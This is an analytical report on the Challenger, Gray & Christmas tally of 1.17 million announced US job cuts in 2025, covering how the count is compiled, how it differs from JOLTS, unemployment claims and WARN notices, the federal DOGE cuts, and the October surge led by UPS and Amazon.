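# The 1.17 Million US Job Cuts Announced in 2025, as Counted by Challenger, Gray &amp; Christmas

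## What the Challenger report counts and how it is compiled

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted 1,170,821 job cuts announced by US employers between January and November 2025. It published the figure on 4 December 2025, and its report for December, *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026), leaves it unchanged. The figure is the sum of eleven monthly tallies of positions that employers had publicly said they would eliminate. It does not measure how many people lost their jobs, because an employer can announce the end of a vacant post, take years to carry out a cut, or drop the plan.

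### The firm and its interest in the subject

James E. Challenger founded the firm in 1966. It sells outplacement services, which employers buy to help the people they dismiss find new work. Its early customers included Motorola, McDonald's and United Airlines. The monthly report on job cuts keeps the firm's name in front of companies that are cutting jobs, which are its potential customers. Andy Challenger, who comments on the numbers in the releases, is the firm's chief revenue officer. In 2014, Statistical Ideas, a blog by a former proprietary trader who had telephoned the firm, called the firm's marketing of the report "highly effective".

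A commercial interest is not evidence of a slanted count. The firm reports falls as well as rises, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025), released on 4 December, called the drop in November "certainly a positive sign". But the interest may affect where the firm puts its effort. An outplacement firm has good reason to find and publicise announcements, and much less reason to pay someone to check a year later which of the announced cuts were made.

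The series starts in 1989, and the figures for its first years look imprecise. According to Statistical Ideas, a predecessor organization was collecting the data then. The firm's table shows exactly 500,000 cuts for 1992, with 151,849 in the third quarter and 151,850 in the fourth. Actual counts for two quarters would rarely be that close, so someone probably started with a round annual figure and split what remained after the first two quarters evenly between the last two.

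### How the firm compiles the count

The Challenger report contains very little about its method. The December 2025 edition has two short notes beneath its summary table, one about early retirement and one about location, but neither covers where the announcements come from. The report has tables by industry, state and reason but no list of companies, so an outside reader cannot examine the plans behind the total, check them for double counting or follow up on them.

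Outside sources disagree about where Challenger gets its data. CME Group (2025), an exchange operator, says the count is based on mass layoff data from state labor departments. Statistical Ideas says Challenger gathers company news and arranges it in a table.

The broader description fits the numbers better. State labor departments receive WARN notices, which US law requires larger employers to file before a mass layoff or plant closing. Ordinary government agencies do not have to file them, yet the firm listed 308,167 government cuts for 2025, most of them federal. *Advance Layoff Notices and Aggregate Job Loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2022), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that notices covered roughly 270,000 workers a year from 2014 to 2019, in states with almost 85 percent of the country's new unemployment claims. Challenger's annual totals for those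 years were between about 419,000 and 599,000. State notices can therefore supply only part of the count, and the rest has to come from news reports, company statements and filings with securities regulators.

The firm records the number of positions in each announcement under the month it was made. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025), the firm tracked nearly 450 separate plans that month, an average of about 340 positions per plan. It assigns each cut one of 30 industries, one place, and one of 28 cited reasons. The 2025 tables by industry, state and reason each add up to the full-year total of 1,206,374, so every cut appears once in each table.

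The firm lists each cut at the location of the layoff or at the corporate headquarters, depending on what the announcement states. In practice, it uses the headquarters when the employer names no site. This is why the District of Columbia leads the 2025 table with 303,778 cuts, although most federal employees work outside the capital. The state figures therefore don't reliably show where jobs were lost, especially in places with many head offices.

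Classifying the reasons for cuts takes more judgement, because an employer can describe the same plan as cost-cutting, restructuring or a response to market conditions, and the firm has a separate category for each. It also adds categories in response to events. The 2025 list includes tariffs, the expiry of a tax credit for electric vehicles, and "DOGE Actions", named after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's effort to shrink the federal government. Artificial intelligence has had its own category since 2023. Another category, "Technological Update (possibly AI)", covers 20,219 cuts, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report September 2025* (2025) used the word "likely" for the same cuts. The firm recorded no reason for a further 21,918 cuts in 2025.

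The count sometimes includes mistakes, and the firm corrects some of them. In September 2015, Challenger, Gray & Christmas withdrew a listing of 9,100 cuts at the chemical companies DuPont and Chemours. Chemours's spinoff from DuPont had eliminated 5 to 7 percent of 9,100 jobs, or between 455 and 637. The entry apparently gave the size of the workforce instead of the number of cuts. In January 2026, the firm also corrected the comparison with 2024 that it had published alongside the 1,170,821 figure, but the figure itself did not change.

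Apart from correcting any errors, Challenger does not appear to revise its counts when employers change their plans. A plan announced in winter stays in that season's total even if the employer drops it in spring. O'Reilly's *Corporate Layoff Announcements*, an older handbook entry, states that the firm makes no revisions to data it has already released. The 2025 figures are consistent with this, as the totals for September and October were the same in January 2026 as in November 2025.

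### What an announced cut may include

An announced job cut is a position that an employer has publicly said it will eliminate, whether or not the employer later dismisses anyone.

The total includes some people who leave by choice. According to the December report's note on early retirement, employers identify some reductions as workers who will take early retirement offers or "other special considerations" to leave. These include buyouts, in which an employee accepts money to resign. Challenger's list of reasons attributes only 1,295 cuts in 2025 to voluntary severance and buyouts, but that figure cannot cover all the buyouts in the total. If a company offers buyouts as part of a restructuring, Challenger has to choose one reason for those cuts and may well choose restructuring.

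Other cuts involve no departing employee. According to CME Group's notes for 2026, an employer may be eliminating unfilled positions or withdrawing earlier plans to hire. An announcement of 5,000 cuts could therefore mean that fewer than 5,000 current employees lose their jobs.

The timing of announced cuts also varies widely, because announcements include plans for weeks, months or even years ahead (CME Group, 2024). On 24 September 2015, for example, the machinery maker Caterpillar announced that it would cut 5,000 workers by the end of 2016 and might cut 5,000 more.

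Moeller (2005), in *Challenger Layoffs Jumped*, a note for the data company Haver Analytics, warned that employers achieve many announced cuts through early retirement or attrition (not replacing people who leave anyway), and that others "just never occur". The warning still applies, given how the report is designed. Neither Moeller nor the Challenger report gives the share of cuts that never happen, so readers can't scale the total down to actual dismissals.

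The firm does not seasonally adjust its figures. Since 1989 the first quarter has averaged 207,756 announced cuts and the third 176,025, and Andy Challenger describes December as "typically slow", so comparing a month with the same month a year earlier is safer than comparing it with the month before. Even then, announcements by one or two very large employers can change a monthly figure substantially.

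Challenger adds up the announcements it finds. It does not estimate the cuts it misses, unlike government statisticians, who survey a sample of workplaces and weight the answers to represent the whole country. A restaurant that lets six people go will not be in the total. CME Group adds that the count leaves out jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer period, which even a large company can do without announcing it. The total also depends on how openly companies talk about cuts and how closely journalists follow them, so it could rise or fall even if the number of dismissals stayed the same.

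Statistical Ideas mainly criticized the series for this lack of any correction for completeness, and cited two examples. Announced cuts kept rising after the economy began to recover in 1991, and the series makes the downturn of the early 2000s look worse for workers than the recession of 2008–09. The first example is weak, because unemployment also kept rising until the middle of 1992. The second is harder to dismiss, because unemployment reached 10 percent in 2009 and never came near that in the early 2000s. The earlier downturn may have hit large companies that announce job cuts especially hard. If so, the series tracks those companies better than it tracks the labor market.

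### Layoffs and discharges, initial claims and WARN notices

Three other sources record job loss in the United States, and each of them sees something that the Challenger count does not.

The closest thing to a national count of dismissals is the estimate of layoffs and discharges in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Data Definitions* describe these as involuntary separations initiated by the employer. They include cuts from downsizing and plant closings, but also firings for cause, the end of seasonal jobs, and layoffs of more than seven days from which the worker later returns. Voluntary departures count as quits, except for retirements, which fall under "other separations" along with deaths, disability and transfers to another location. The definitions do not mention buyouts, but an employee who accepts one would normally be counted under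 quits or retirements, not layoffs.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics asks about 21,000 workplaces each month how many people left the payroll for its Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS). The survey covers private nonfarm employers and civilian government in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Bureau's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*. The Bureau seasonally adjusts the results, revises each month's estimate once in the following month, and revises five years of data every year. JOLTS includes small, unannounced dismissals that Challenger cannot find, and records them in the month they happen.

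Krolikowski and Lunsford put the publication lag for JOLTS data at two months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* lists the survey's standard questions, which cover employment, openings, hires and the three kinds of separation, but not why an employer let people go. The Bureau also keeps individual companies' answers confidential. Announcements remain the quicker source for employers' reasons and for individual companies' plans.

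Initial claims are new applications for unemployment insurance, reported weekly. The St. Louis Fed's FRED page *Initial Claims (ICSA)* defines an initial claim as one that an unemployed person files after a separation from an employer to request a decision on basic eligibility. A claim gives no information about the employer's future plans. People usually file soon after losing a job, which makes the series the fastest of the official measures. But it is not a count of layoffs. Many dismissed workers never apply, and Krolikowski and Lunsford point out that the share who do changes over the business cycle. The Boston Fed's *Average Weekly Initial Claims for Unemployment Insurance* also includes notices that begin a second or later period of eligibility, so one person can file more than once.

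WARN notices resemble the Challenger count most closely, because they too record intentions. The name comes from the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act. The federal rules, in the eCFR's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989), apply to businesses with at least 100 employees, not counting part-timers. Such an employer must give 60 days' notice to the workers, the state and the local government in these cases:

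- a plant closing that costs 50 or more full-time employees their jobs at a single site within 30 days;
- a mass layoff of 50 or more full-time employees at a single site, if they make up at least a third of its full-time workforce;
- a mass layoff of 500 or more at a single site, whatever their share.

Smaller rounds of cuts count if together they reach these thresholds within 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes. Voluntary departures, retirements, dismissals for cause and jobs at foreign sites do not count. Some states have stricter rules than the federal law, such as New York, which requires 90 days' notice.

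A WARN notice gives a named employer, an address and an expected date, which a Challenger total does not. But Krolikowski and Lunsford estimate that WARN notices cover only about 1.5 percent of private layoffs and discharges, which ran at some 17 million a year from 2014 to 2018, and about 2 percent of initial unemployment claims. The Challenger totals averaged roughly 513,000 a year over the same period, or about 3 percent of the 17 million, though not every announced cut was a dismissal.

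Employers do not have to carry out the layoffs in a WARN notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*, a 2013 primer, cites a federal audit that could match only 717 of 5,349 notices (13 percent) to specific mass layoffs or closings. Some of the unmatched notices may still have led to layoffs, because both sets of records were imperfect. The auditors also found 1,257 events that seemed to require a notice but had none. Krolikowski and Lunsford found that when the number of workers under notice rises in a state, initial unemployment claims there tend to rise too, most clearly over the next two months. This lends some support to the idea that announcements carry early information, but it does not show that the Challenger count, which is looser than a count of dated legal notices, does so equally well.

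### One announcement in four sets of records

An invented example shows the differences. In January, a manufacturer based in Ohio announces that it will eliminate 1,000 positions over 18 months. Of these, 300 are vacant, 200 belong to employees who accept buyouts and leave in March, and 100 are at a factory in Portugal. The remaining 400 are dismissals in the United States. The company closes a factory in Indiana in September, dismissing its 240 full-time workers, and dismisses 160 of the 2,000 people at its head office in eight groups of 20, one every two months from April until June of the next year.

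| Source | What it records | When |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger report | 1,000 announced cuts, or possibly 900 | January |
| WARN notices | 240 workers at the Indiana factory | July |
| Layoffs and discharges (JOLTS) | 400 dismissals | 240 in September, and 20 every second month from April to the following June |
| Initial claims | Probably fewer than 400 from the dismissed workers | In the weeks after each departure |

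It is unclear whether Challenger would count the jobs at the Portuguese factory. The report's notes do not mention jobs abroad, and its state table lists only cuts in the United States. Challenger can leave out the foreign jobs if the company lists them separately, but if the company gives only the total, Challenger has little choice but to enter 1,000. It counts the vacant posts and the buyouts in either case.

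The company files no federal WARN notice for the head office, because no more than 40 people leave it within any 90 days. The 200 employees who take buyouts appear in JOLTS in March, but as quits or retirements. Some of them might also file an initial claim, which is only a request for a decision on eligibility. The 300 vacant posts never appear as separations, though job openings in JOLTS could fall if the company had been recruiting for them. All the JOLTS entries here are simplified, because the survey is a sample and may not include this company's workplaces. In that case, the answers of similar workplaces are used to represent them.

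Annual totals differ for the same reasons. Challenger counts all 1,000 positions in the year of the announcement, but the company dismisses 340 people in that calendar year and the other 60 in the next. If new orders arrive in June and the company decides to keep the Indiana factory open, it dismisses only 100 people in the first year and sends no WARN notice, but Challenger's January total still includes all 1,000 positions.

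## January to September 2025: federal cuts, then retailers and technology companies

Employers announced 49,795 job cuts in January 2025, 40 percent fewer than in January 2024. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *January 2025 Job Cuts Announced by US-Based Companies Rise 28% to 49,795* (2025) lists technology companies first with 7,488 and retailers second with 6,419. The most common reason was closing stores, plants and departments. Andy Challenger called the month "relatively quiet" but said major announcements had already come in the first days of February.

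The monthly count rose to 275,240 in March, the third-highest on record after April and May 2020, and fell to 47,999 by June. The table separates government, which in 2025 meant mostly federal agencies, from all other employers. It draws on Challenger, Gray & Christmas's monthly releases and its tables for September.

| Month (2025) | All employers | Government | All other employers |
|---|---|---|---|
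| January | 49,795 | 288 | 49,507 |
| February | 172,017 | 62,242 | 109,775 |
| March | 275,240 | 216,215 | 59,025 |
| April | 105,441 | 2,782 | 102,659 |
| May | 93,816 | 2,600 | 91,216 |
| June | 47,999 | 3,801 | 44,198 |
| July | 62,075 | 3,666 | 58,409 |
| August | 85,979 | 2,979 | 83,000 |
| September | 54,064 | 4,482 | 49,582 |
| Nine months | 946,426 | 299,755 | 646,671 |

The monthly figures for government job cuts add up to 700 less than the nine-month total, apparently because Challenger moved 700 earlier cuts into the government sector when it prepared its March report.

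Federal agencies and retailers accounted for most of the increase in announced job cuts in February. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *February 2025 Job Cuts Surge on DOGE Actions, Retail Woes* (2025) attributes 62,242 cuts to 17 federal agencies and 38,956 to retailers. The government accounted for all of the increase in March, while cuts announced by other employers fell by almost half. Andy Challenger said March would have been "a fairly quiet month for layoffs" without the federal plans.

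Government announcements nearly stopped in April, but the total stayed above 100,000. Technology companies announced 27,021 cuts and warehousing companies 22,050, according to CME Group (2025). The warehousing figure probably includes the 20,000 cuts that the parcel company UPS planned that month. Employers blamed market and economic conditions for 45 percent of April's cuts. In May the services sector, which includes commercial cleaners and temporary staffing agencies, announced more cuts than any other. Its 22,492 cuts were the most since May 2020, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *May 2025 Job Cuts Up 47% Over Same Month Last Year* (2025).

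June had the fewest cuts of the nine months, slightly fewer than June 2024. The count rose in July, when technology companies announced 13,037 cuts and the firm listed more than 10,000 cuts under AI. August's increase came mainly from two industries. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report August 2025* (2025) gives 19,112 cuts for pharmaceutical companies and 18,092 for financial firms, together 43 percent of the month's total. It also places 35,065 of August's cuts in New Jersey, ten times as many as in July, so a few large employers with head offices there may account for much of the rise. In September no industry announced more than 6,290 cuts, and the total was 26 percent lower than in September 2024.

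### How federal plans entered the count

The Trump administration used several methods at once to shrink the federal workforce. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), a June 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, describes four of them:

- a freeze on most hiring;
- a deferred resignation program, in which employees who agreed to resign or retire by 30 September 2025 could stay on paid leave until then;
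- the dismissal of unwanted probationary employees, meaning people still in a trial period after being hired or promoted;
- preparations for reductions in force, the formal federal procedure for eliminating positions.

Challenger put most of the resulting cuts under DOGE Actions, a category that totaled 63,583 at the end of February. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Federal Cuts Dominate March 2025 Total* (2025), March added 216,670, bringing the two-month total to 280,253 at 27 agencies. The March figure is slightly higher than the 216,215 for the government sector because DOGE Actions also covers federal contractors.

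The release does not break down the 216,215 cuts by agency or name the documents behind them. Several had become public in March, including the Education Department's notice of a reduction in force (11 March), the Small Business Administration's reorganization plan (21 March) and a Defense Department memorandum on its workforce (28 March), all listed by George Mason University. The Education Department and the Small Business Administration together had fewer than 13,000 employees at the end of 2024, so most of the cuts must have come from larger agencies.

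The largest plan with a published number was at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs health care and benefits for military veterans. On 4 March its chief of staff, Christopher Syrek, sent senior officials a memo about a reorganization. *Trump administration plans to cut 80,000 employees from Veterans Affairs* (Associated Press, 2025) reported that the aim was to return to the 2019 staffing level of just under 400,000. *83,000 VA workers targeted for layoffs by August* (Hersey, 2025) reported that the department meant to carry out the plan by August and to work on it with DOGE. The memo was internal and was leaked, although the department's secretary, Doug Collins, also spoke of a goal of 70,000 to 80,000 job cuts.

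*DOGE actions contribute to highest level of layoffs since 2020*, published by the human resources association SHRM, reports that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, was also drafting proposals to halve its staff of 90,000 through layoffs, attrition and buyouts. If Challenger counted both this plan and the Veterans Affairs plan in full, they make up about 125,000 of the 280,253. It is hard to see how the March figure could have been so large without the Veterans Affairs plan.

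The firm had treated earlier government plans the same way. In March 2024 it counted 10,000 cuts planned at Veterans Affairs and 24,000 in the Army. In September 2011 a single Army plan for 50,000 cuts made up most of the government total.

Some news coverage reported the planned cuts as dismissals that had already happened. CBS News, citing Challenger, reported that more than 216,000 government employees had been "fired from their jobs in March". Bloomberg Government's *DOGE-Related Plans to Cut Jobs Top 280,000 in Challenger Report* (2025) was more careful, saying it was unclear whether all the announced cuts would become job losses.

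The count also left out people who were actually dismissed. In February and March the administration tried to remove tens of thousands of probationary employees. Challenger did not count them as a group, though some may have been included in individual agencies' plans. The DOGE figure relies heavily on cuts that agencies said they would make later, and may omit some dismissals that had already happened.

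February and March account for 95 percent of the cuts in this category, which stopped growing in September at 293,753. Of that total, 289,363 were federal workers and 4,390 were contractors. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) shows the same pattern for government employers as a whole, with 279,445 cuts in the first quarter and 28,722 in the other nine months.

### What became of the largest plans

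The Department of Veterans Affairs dropped its mass layoff four months after the memo. The department said in *VA to reduce staff by nearly 30K by end of FY2025* (2025), a press release of 8 July, that it had considered a reduction in force of up to 15 percent but no longer needed one. It expected to lose nearly 30,000 employees by the end of September through the hiring freeze, deferred resignations, early retirement and normal attrition. GAO counted 480,075 employees at the end of 2024 and 445,256 in January 2026, a fall of 34,819, which is less than half of the 80,000 in the memo.

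Challenger's figures did not reflect this change. Its government total rose by 3,666 in July, and the December report still gives 279,445 for the first quarter, the number Challenger published in April. If the 80,000 were in the March count, they are also in the full-year total of 1,170,821.

The government did not fully carry out its plan to halve the Internal Revenue Service either. The plan implied cutting 45,000 employees at the IRS alone, but the whole Treasury, which includes the IRS, lost about 30,600 during the year, or 26 percent of its staff.

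Other agencies came much closer to the cuts they had announced, or exceeded them. The Education Department lost 46 percent of its staff and the Small Business Administration 37 percent. At the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran foreign aid, 258 of 4,895 employees remained in January 2026. But these agencies were small, so even the near-closure of USAID removed fewer than 5,000 people.

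Courts delayed or reversed some of the cuts. Two federal judges ordered about 20 agencies to reinstate probationary employees, and another judge paused large reductions in force at about as many agencies. Higher courts then suspended all three orders. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report June 2025* (2025) described many of the year's government cuts as "in legal limbo". A month later, the firm's *Summer Lull Ends* (2025) added that courts had let many of them go ahead. The firm counted the cuts in full throughout.

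Agencies also recalled 24,000 probationary employees, according to court filings. Challenger found 3,972 rescinded federal layoffs by the end of March, and in September another 5,656 rescinded layoffs and attempts to rehire at eight agencies. It recorded both figures as hiring plans and did not subtract them from the cuts. The Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, counted 26,511 occasions on which the administration abruptly fired people and then hired them back, according to The Jackpot's *Charted*, a repost of an article by the news site Axios.

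The last group of cancelled cuts dates from October, when agencies began new reductions in force. A federal court halted them on 15 October. On 12 November Congress voided every notice issued since 1 October and barred new ones until the end of January 2026. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025) lists 9,058 cuts under "Federal Cuts/Shutdown", a category separate from DOGE Actions. The category does not appear in the September tables, and all but 75 of its cuts were announced in October. If it covers the October notices, as its name suggests, the total published on 4 December includes several thousand cuts that Congress had cancelled three weeks earlier.

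### Resignations, retirements and dismissals in official records

Official records of departures ran months behind the announcements. By the end of June, Challenger had counted 288,628 announced government job cuts. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026), an earlier edition from February, found that 23 agencies had by then removed 358 people through reductions in force. They had also approved 143,904 deferred resignations, but only 593 of those employees had formally left, and the rest were on paid leave. *Latest FedScope data offers a glimpse into federal workforce changes under DOGE*, from the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, notes that official statistics still counted people on leave as active, including almost everyone at USAID. Low departure figures in the summer of 2025 therefore did not show that the plans had failed.

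The figures for the full year are a better test. Twenty-two large agencies reported 377,722 departures to GAO for the period from January 2025 to early January 2026:

| How employees left | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred resignation program | 128,589 | 34% |
| Other resignations and retirements | 185,005 | 49% |
| Other terminations, including for performance or conduct and expired temporary appointments | 39,848 | 11% |
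| Dismissal during a probationary or trial period | 6,697 | 2% |
| Reduction in force | 6,331 | 2% |
| Deaths, transfers to other agencies and other | 11,252 | 3% |

The second row includes 10,243 early retirements that agencies linked to a reorganization or reduction in force, and 2,235 people who resigned or retired to avoid an involuntary measure such as dismissal.

The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, published lower totals in December. It estimated that 317,000 employees left in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). About 24,000 of these departures were involuntary, including 17,000 through reductions in force. Bloomberg News' *Government Says Fed Workforce Down 317,000 Workers in 2025* (2025) reports that about 144,000 people had taken the deferred resignation offer.

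The two sources give different counts of reductions in force, 17,000 and 6,331. USAID's absence from GAO's full-year data could explain up to about 4,600 of the difference, but the rest is unexplained. GAO's higher total for all departures is easier to explain, because it includes temporary staff and transfers between agencies.

On either set of figures, dismissals were a small part of the federal job cuts. GAO's table shows 52,876 terminations. Even if all of them count as job cuts, they equal only 18 percent of the 289,363 federal workers that Challenger placed under DOGE Actions. Counting them all overstates the cuts, because agencies dismiss people for poor performance and let temporary appointments expire in any year.

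Accounts differ on whether the resignations were voluntary. A spokesperson for the personnel agency told Axios' *Charted* (2026) that the deferred resignation program was "fully voluntary, full stop", but the same article describes most of those who left as having been pushed out. Employees received the offer while the administration was telling agencies to prepare layoffs, and some probably resigned because they expected to lose their jobs anyway. The personnel records cannot settle the question because they show only the procedure by which someone left.

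The announced number looks much more accurate as a forecast of how much the federal workforce would shrink. Even after hiring about 127,000 people, the 22 agencies had nearly 256,000 fewer employees in January 2026 than at the end of 2024, a fall of 11 percent. Adding the Small Business Administration and USAID, which did not give GAO data for the whole year, brings the decline to about 264,000, or 91 percent of the 289,363 announced cuts.

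The March figure came close to the eventual fall in federal employment partly by luck. Veterans Affairs shrank by far less than it had planned, while the Defense Department lost about 83,000 civilian employees, more than any other agency. Much of the decline also came from ordinary resignations and retirements during a hiring freeze, and the March figure was at least five times the number of people fired.

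### Retail, technology, tariffs and lost grants

From January to September, employers outside government announced 646,671 job cuts, 13 percent more than the 571,503 they announced in the same months of 2024. Several large industries, however, announced fewer cuts than the year before.

| Industry | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 28,440 | 86,233 | +57,793 |
| Warehousing | 17,538 | 42,540 | +25,002 |
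| Services | 37,465 | 61,590 | +24,125 |
| Non-profits | 4,849 | 22,823 | +17,974 |
| Pharmaceuticals | 12,327 | 23,510 | +11,183 |
| Finance | 36,217 | 46,386 | +10,169 |
| Technology | 116,856 | 107,878 | −8,978 |
| Automotive | 30,984 | 20,784 | −10,200 |

Retail added almost 58,000 cuts, about three quarters of the net increase outside government. Close to half of the retail total came in February, when some major chains were closing and others were restructuring, according to CME Group. Challenger attributed 239 cuts to bankruptcy in January and 35,411 by the end of February, but only about 2,200 more by the end of September. Ohio's count rose from 2,951 to 22,592 in February, and one or two chains with head offices there probably account for most of that increase.

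Retailers announced another 11,709 cuts in March, 7,235 in April and 11,483 in May, but only 622 in July. The surge in retail came largely from companies closing stores or going out of business. Across all industries, closings accounted for 144,652 cuts in the first nine months of the year, up from 97,590 in the same period of 2024.

Technology companies announced 107,878 cuts by the end of September, more than any other private industry but fewer than in the same months of 2024. April was their largest month. Through July, their total was 36 percent higher than a year earlier, and it fell behind only because they had announced 39,563 cuts in August 2024. Andy Challenger blamed the spread of AI and uncertainty over work visas, among other things, but the firm's own classification attributed only 17,375 cuts to AI across all industries by September.

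The comments and the category totals also differ for tariffs, the import taxes that the administration raised in 2025. Challenger attributed only 63 job cuts to tariffs in the first quarter, all in retail. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *April 2025 Job Cuts Plunge* (2025) added 1,350, and the total reached 5,847 by the end of July. None followed in August or September, and 2,061 more in November brought the category to 7,908, less than 1 percent of the 1,170,821 cuts announced that year. Carmakers mainly cited tariffs for the 4,975 cuts they announced in July, although their total for the year was well below 2024's.

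This is a minimum for the effect of tariffs. A retailer that closes stores because imports have become too expensive may well be counted under closings or bankruptcy instead. The September report also lists tariffs among the pressures behind "Market and Economic Conditions", which accounted for 208,227 cuts by then and was the largest category after DOGE Actions. Nobody can work out from the published tables how many of those cuts tariffs caused.

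The counts by reason are also less settled than the monthly totals. The year-to-date count for restructuring fell from 67,627 cuts through April to 62,015 through May. A running total can fall only if the firm corrects an error or moves cuts to another reason, and the firm did not revise the overall count.

Non-profits announced 22,823 cuts in the first nine months of 2025, including 8,565 in May, up from 4,849 in the same months of 2024. Many of them had lost federal grants. Challenger created a second category, "DOGE Downstream Impact", for cuts at private and non-profit organizations that lost federal funding. It grew from 4,429 cuts at the end of March to 20,976 at the end of September, though federal agencies had announced nearly all of their own cuts by the end of March.

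The two groups only partly overlap. The firm linked 1,375 of the 2,496 cuts that non-profits announced in April to the loss of federal money, and it also cited rising costs and weaker giving as reasons for the sector's troubles. In September, the downstream category grew by 3,630 but non-profits announced only 672 cuts, so most of that month's cuts from lost funding must have been at other employers, such as universities, hospitals or companies with federal contracts.

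Spending cuts by companies similarly led to job cuts at services firms, which announced 61,590 by September, 64 percent more than a year before. Andy Challenger said in the December report that companies under pressure tend to drop vendors and outside services before they reduce their own staff. A cleaning or staffing agency may announce job cuts because its customers are saving money, even if those customers never announce any.

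### The 2025 total without the federal cuts

DOGE Actions make up a quarter of the 1,170,821 cuts announced through November. Without them the total is 877,068, still 21 percent above the 722,566 that Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted across all employers in the first eleven months of 2024. Excluding the 20,976 downstream cuts as well lowers the increase to 18 percent.

This comparison is lopsided, because it removes most government cuts from 2025 and none from 2024. The 2024 figure includes 38,161 government cuts, mainly from the Army and Veterans Affairs plans of that March. A fairer method is to leave government out of both years:

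| January to November | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All employers | 722,566 | 1,170,821 | +62% |
| Government | 38,161 | 308,091 | +707% |
| All other employers | 684,405 | 862,730 | +26% |

The 26 percent increase still includes cuts by federal contractors and organizations that lost federal money. Without them the increase is about 22 percent, so federal policy does not directly explain most of the rise among other employers. Whether government cuts are counted also affects later comparisons. In Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report*, the total for the first eight months of 2026 is 41 percent lower than for the same period of 2025, but only 15 percent lower when government is excluded.

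Most of the increase in announced job cuts outside government came late in the year. By the end of September, non-government employers had announced about 75,000 more cuts than in the first nine months of 2024. That difference grew by nearly 90,000 in October alone.

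## October 2025: 153,074 announced cuts and the part played by UPS and Amazon

Employers announced 153,074 job cuts in October 2025, 183 percent more than in September and 175 percent more than in October 2024. According to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Surpass 1 Million; Highest October Total Since 2003* (2025), released on 6 November, the last higher October total was 171,874 in 2003, when acquisitions in retail and the spread of cell phones led to large announcements. The October 2025 total was also the highest for any fourth-quarter month since 2008.

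The ten-month total rose to 1,099,500, 65 percent above the same period of 2024. The release compares this with 2,304,755 cuts "through October" 2020, but that is the total for all of 2020. CME Group gives 2,162,904 for the first ten months, which does not change the ranking.

The October report came out while a government shutdown was delaying the official jobs figures, so journalists relied on private data. Andy Challenger compared the month with 2003, saying that once again "a disruptive technology is changing the landscape". Yet warehousing had the most cuts of any industry, and most of those seem to have come from UPS, which was giving up much of its business with Amazon.

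| Industry | October 2024 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehousing | 1,366 | 984 | 47,878 |
| Technology | 3,614 | 5,639 | 33,281 |
| Food | 1,781 | 4,074 | 10,622 |
| Industrial goods | 822 | 806 | 8,157 |
| Government | 7 | 4,482 | 7,883 |
| Automotive | 3,330 | 2,750 | 5,365 |
| All other industries | 44,677 | 35,329 | 39,888 |
| Total | 55,597 | 54,064 | 153,074 |

Warehousing and technology made up 53 percent of October's cuts and three quarters of the increase since September. Without these two industries, the count still rose 52 percent, from 47,441 in September to 71,915. This smaller count was also 42 percent higher than in October 2024, even though aerospace and defense companies had announced an unusually high 18,465 cuts that month. Retailers, however, announced slightly fewer cuts than in September, and services firms announced 1,990, down from 6,290.

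Employers' stated reasons changed just as abruptly. Challenger listed 50,437 cuts under cost-cutting, almost twice the 26,848 listed in the previous nine months. It attributed 31,039 to AI, compared with 17,375 from January to September. Market and economic conditions accounted for 21,104 and closings for 16,739. Another 5,146 followed the expiry of the tax credit for electric vehicles. The change in reasons may reflect a few very large plans more than a shift among employers in general.

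### Why large announcements late in the year had become unusual

Andy Challenger called it "surprising" that employers announced so many layoffs in October. He said companies had grown reluctant to announce them in the fourth quarter because dismissing people shortly before the holidays seems particularly cruel and workers can now describe the experience on social media. The firm's figures appear to support him. Announced cuts in the fourth quarter averaged 74,733 a month from 2003 to 2013 and 42,927 a month from 2014 to 2024. October alone averaged 47,086 in the later period.

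Much of this decline has nothing to do with the holidays, because announced cuts became less common in every season. The fourth quarter's share of each period's cuts, calculated from the firm's quarterly table, is a better test. That share fell from 25.6 percent in 2003–2013 to 18.6 percent in 2014–2024. But the financial crisis raised cuts in the last quarter of 2008, and the pandemic raised them in the spring of 2020. Without those two years, the share fell only from 23.8 to 22.4 percent. Employers may well prefer to avoid layoffs before the holidays, but this preference has had a small effect on the count.

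UPS is also a poor example of a company breaking with the custom. It published its figures in late October because its third-quarter results were due, and it had already made most of the job cuts.

### A month dominated by two states

Challenger tracked nearly 450 job-cut plans in October, compared with just under 400 in September and roughly 350 in March, when the large federal plans were announced. From September to October, the number of plans rose by about an eighth, while the number of cuts almost tripled.

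More than half of the cuts announced in October were in two states. Georgia, where UPS is based, had 46,710, and Washington, where Amazon is based, had 40,108. Together they made up 57 percent of the national total. Each state had more announced cuts in October than in the previous nine months combined.

Challenger has not confirmed its October entries for UPS or Amazon, so any estimate of them has to be inferred from the tables. This method has some support because a very large plan noticeably raises the totals in several tables at once. For example, the retailer Target announced 1,800 cuts in October, and the tables show 2,431 cuts in retail and 2,492 in Minnesota, its home state.

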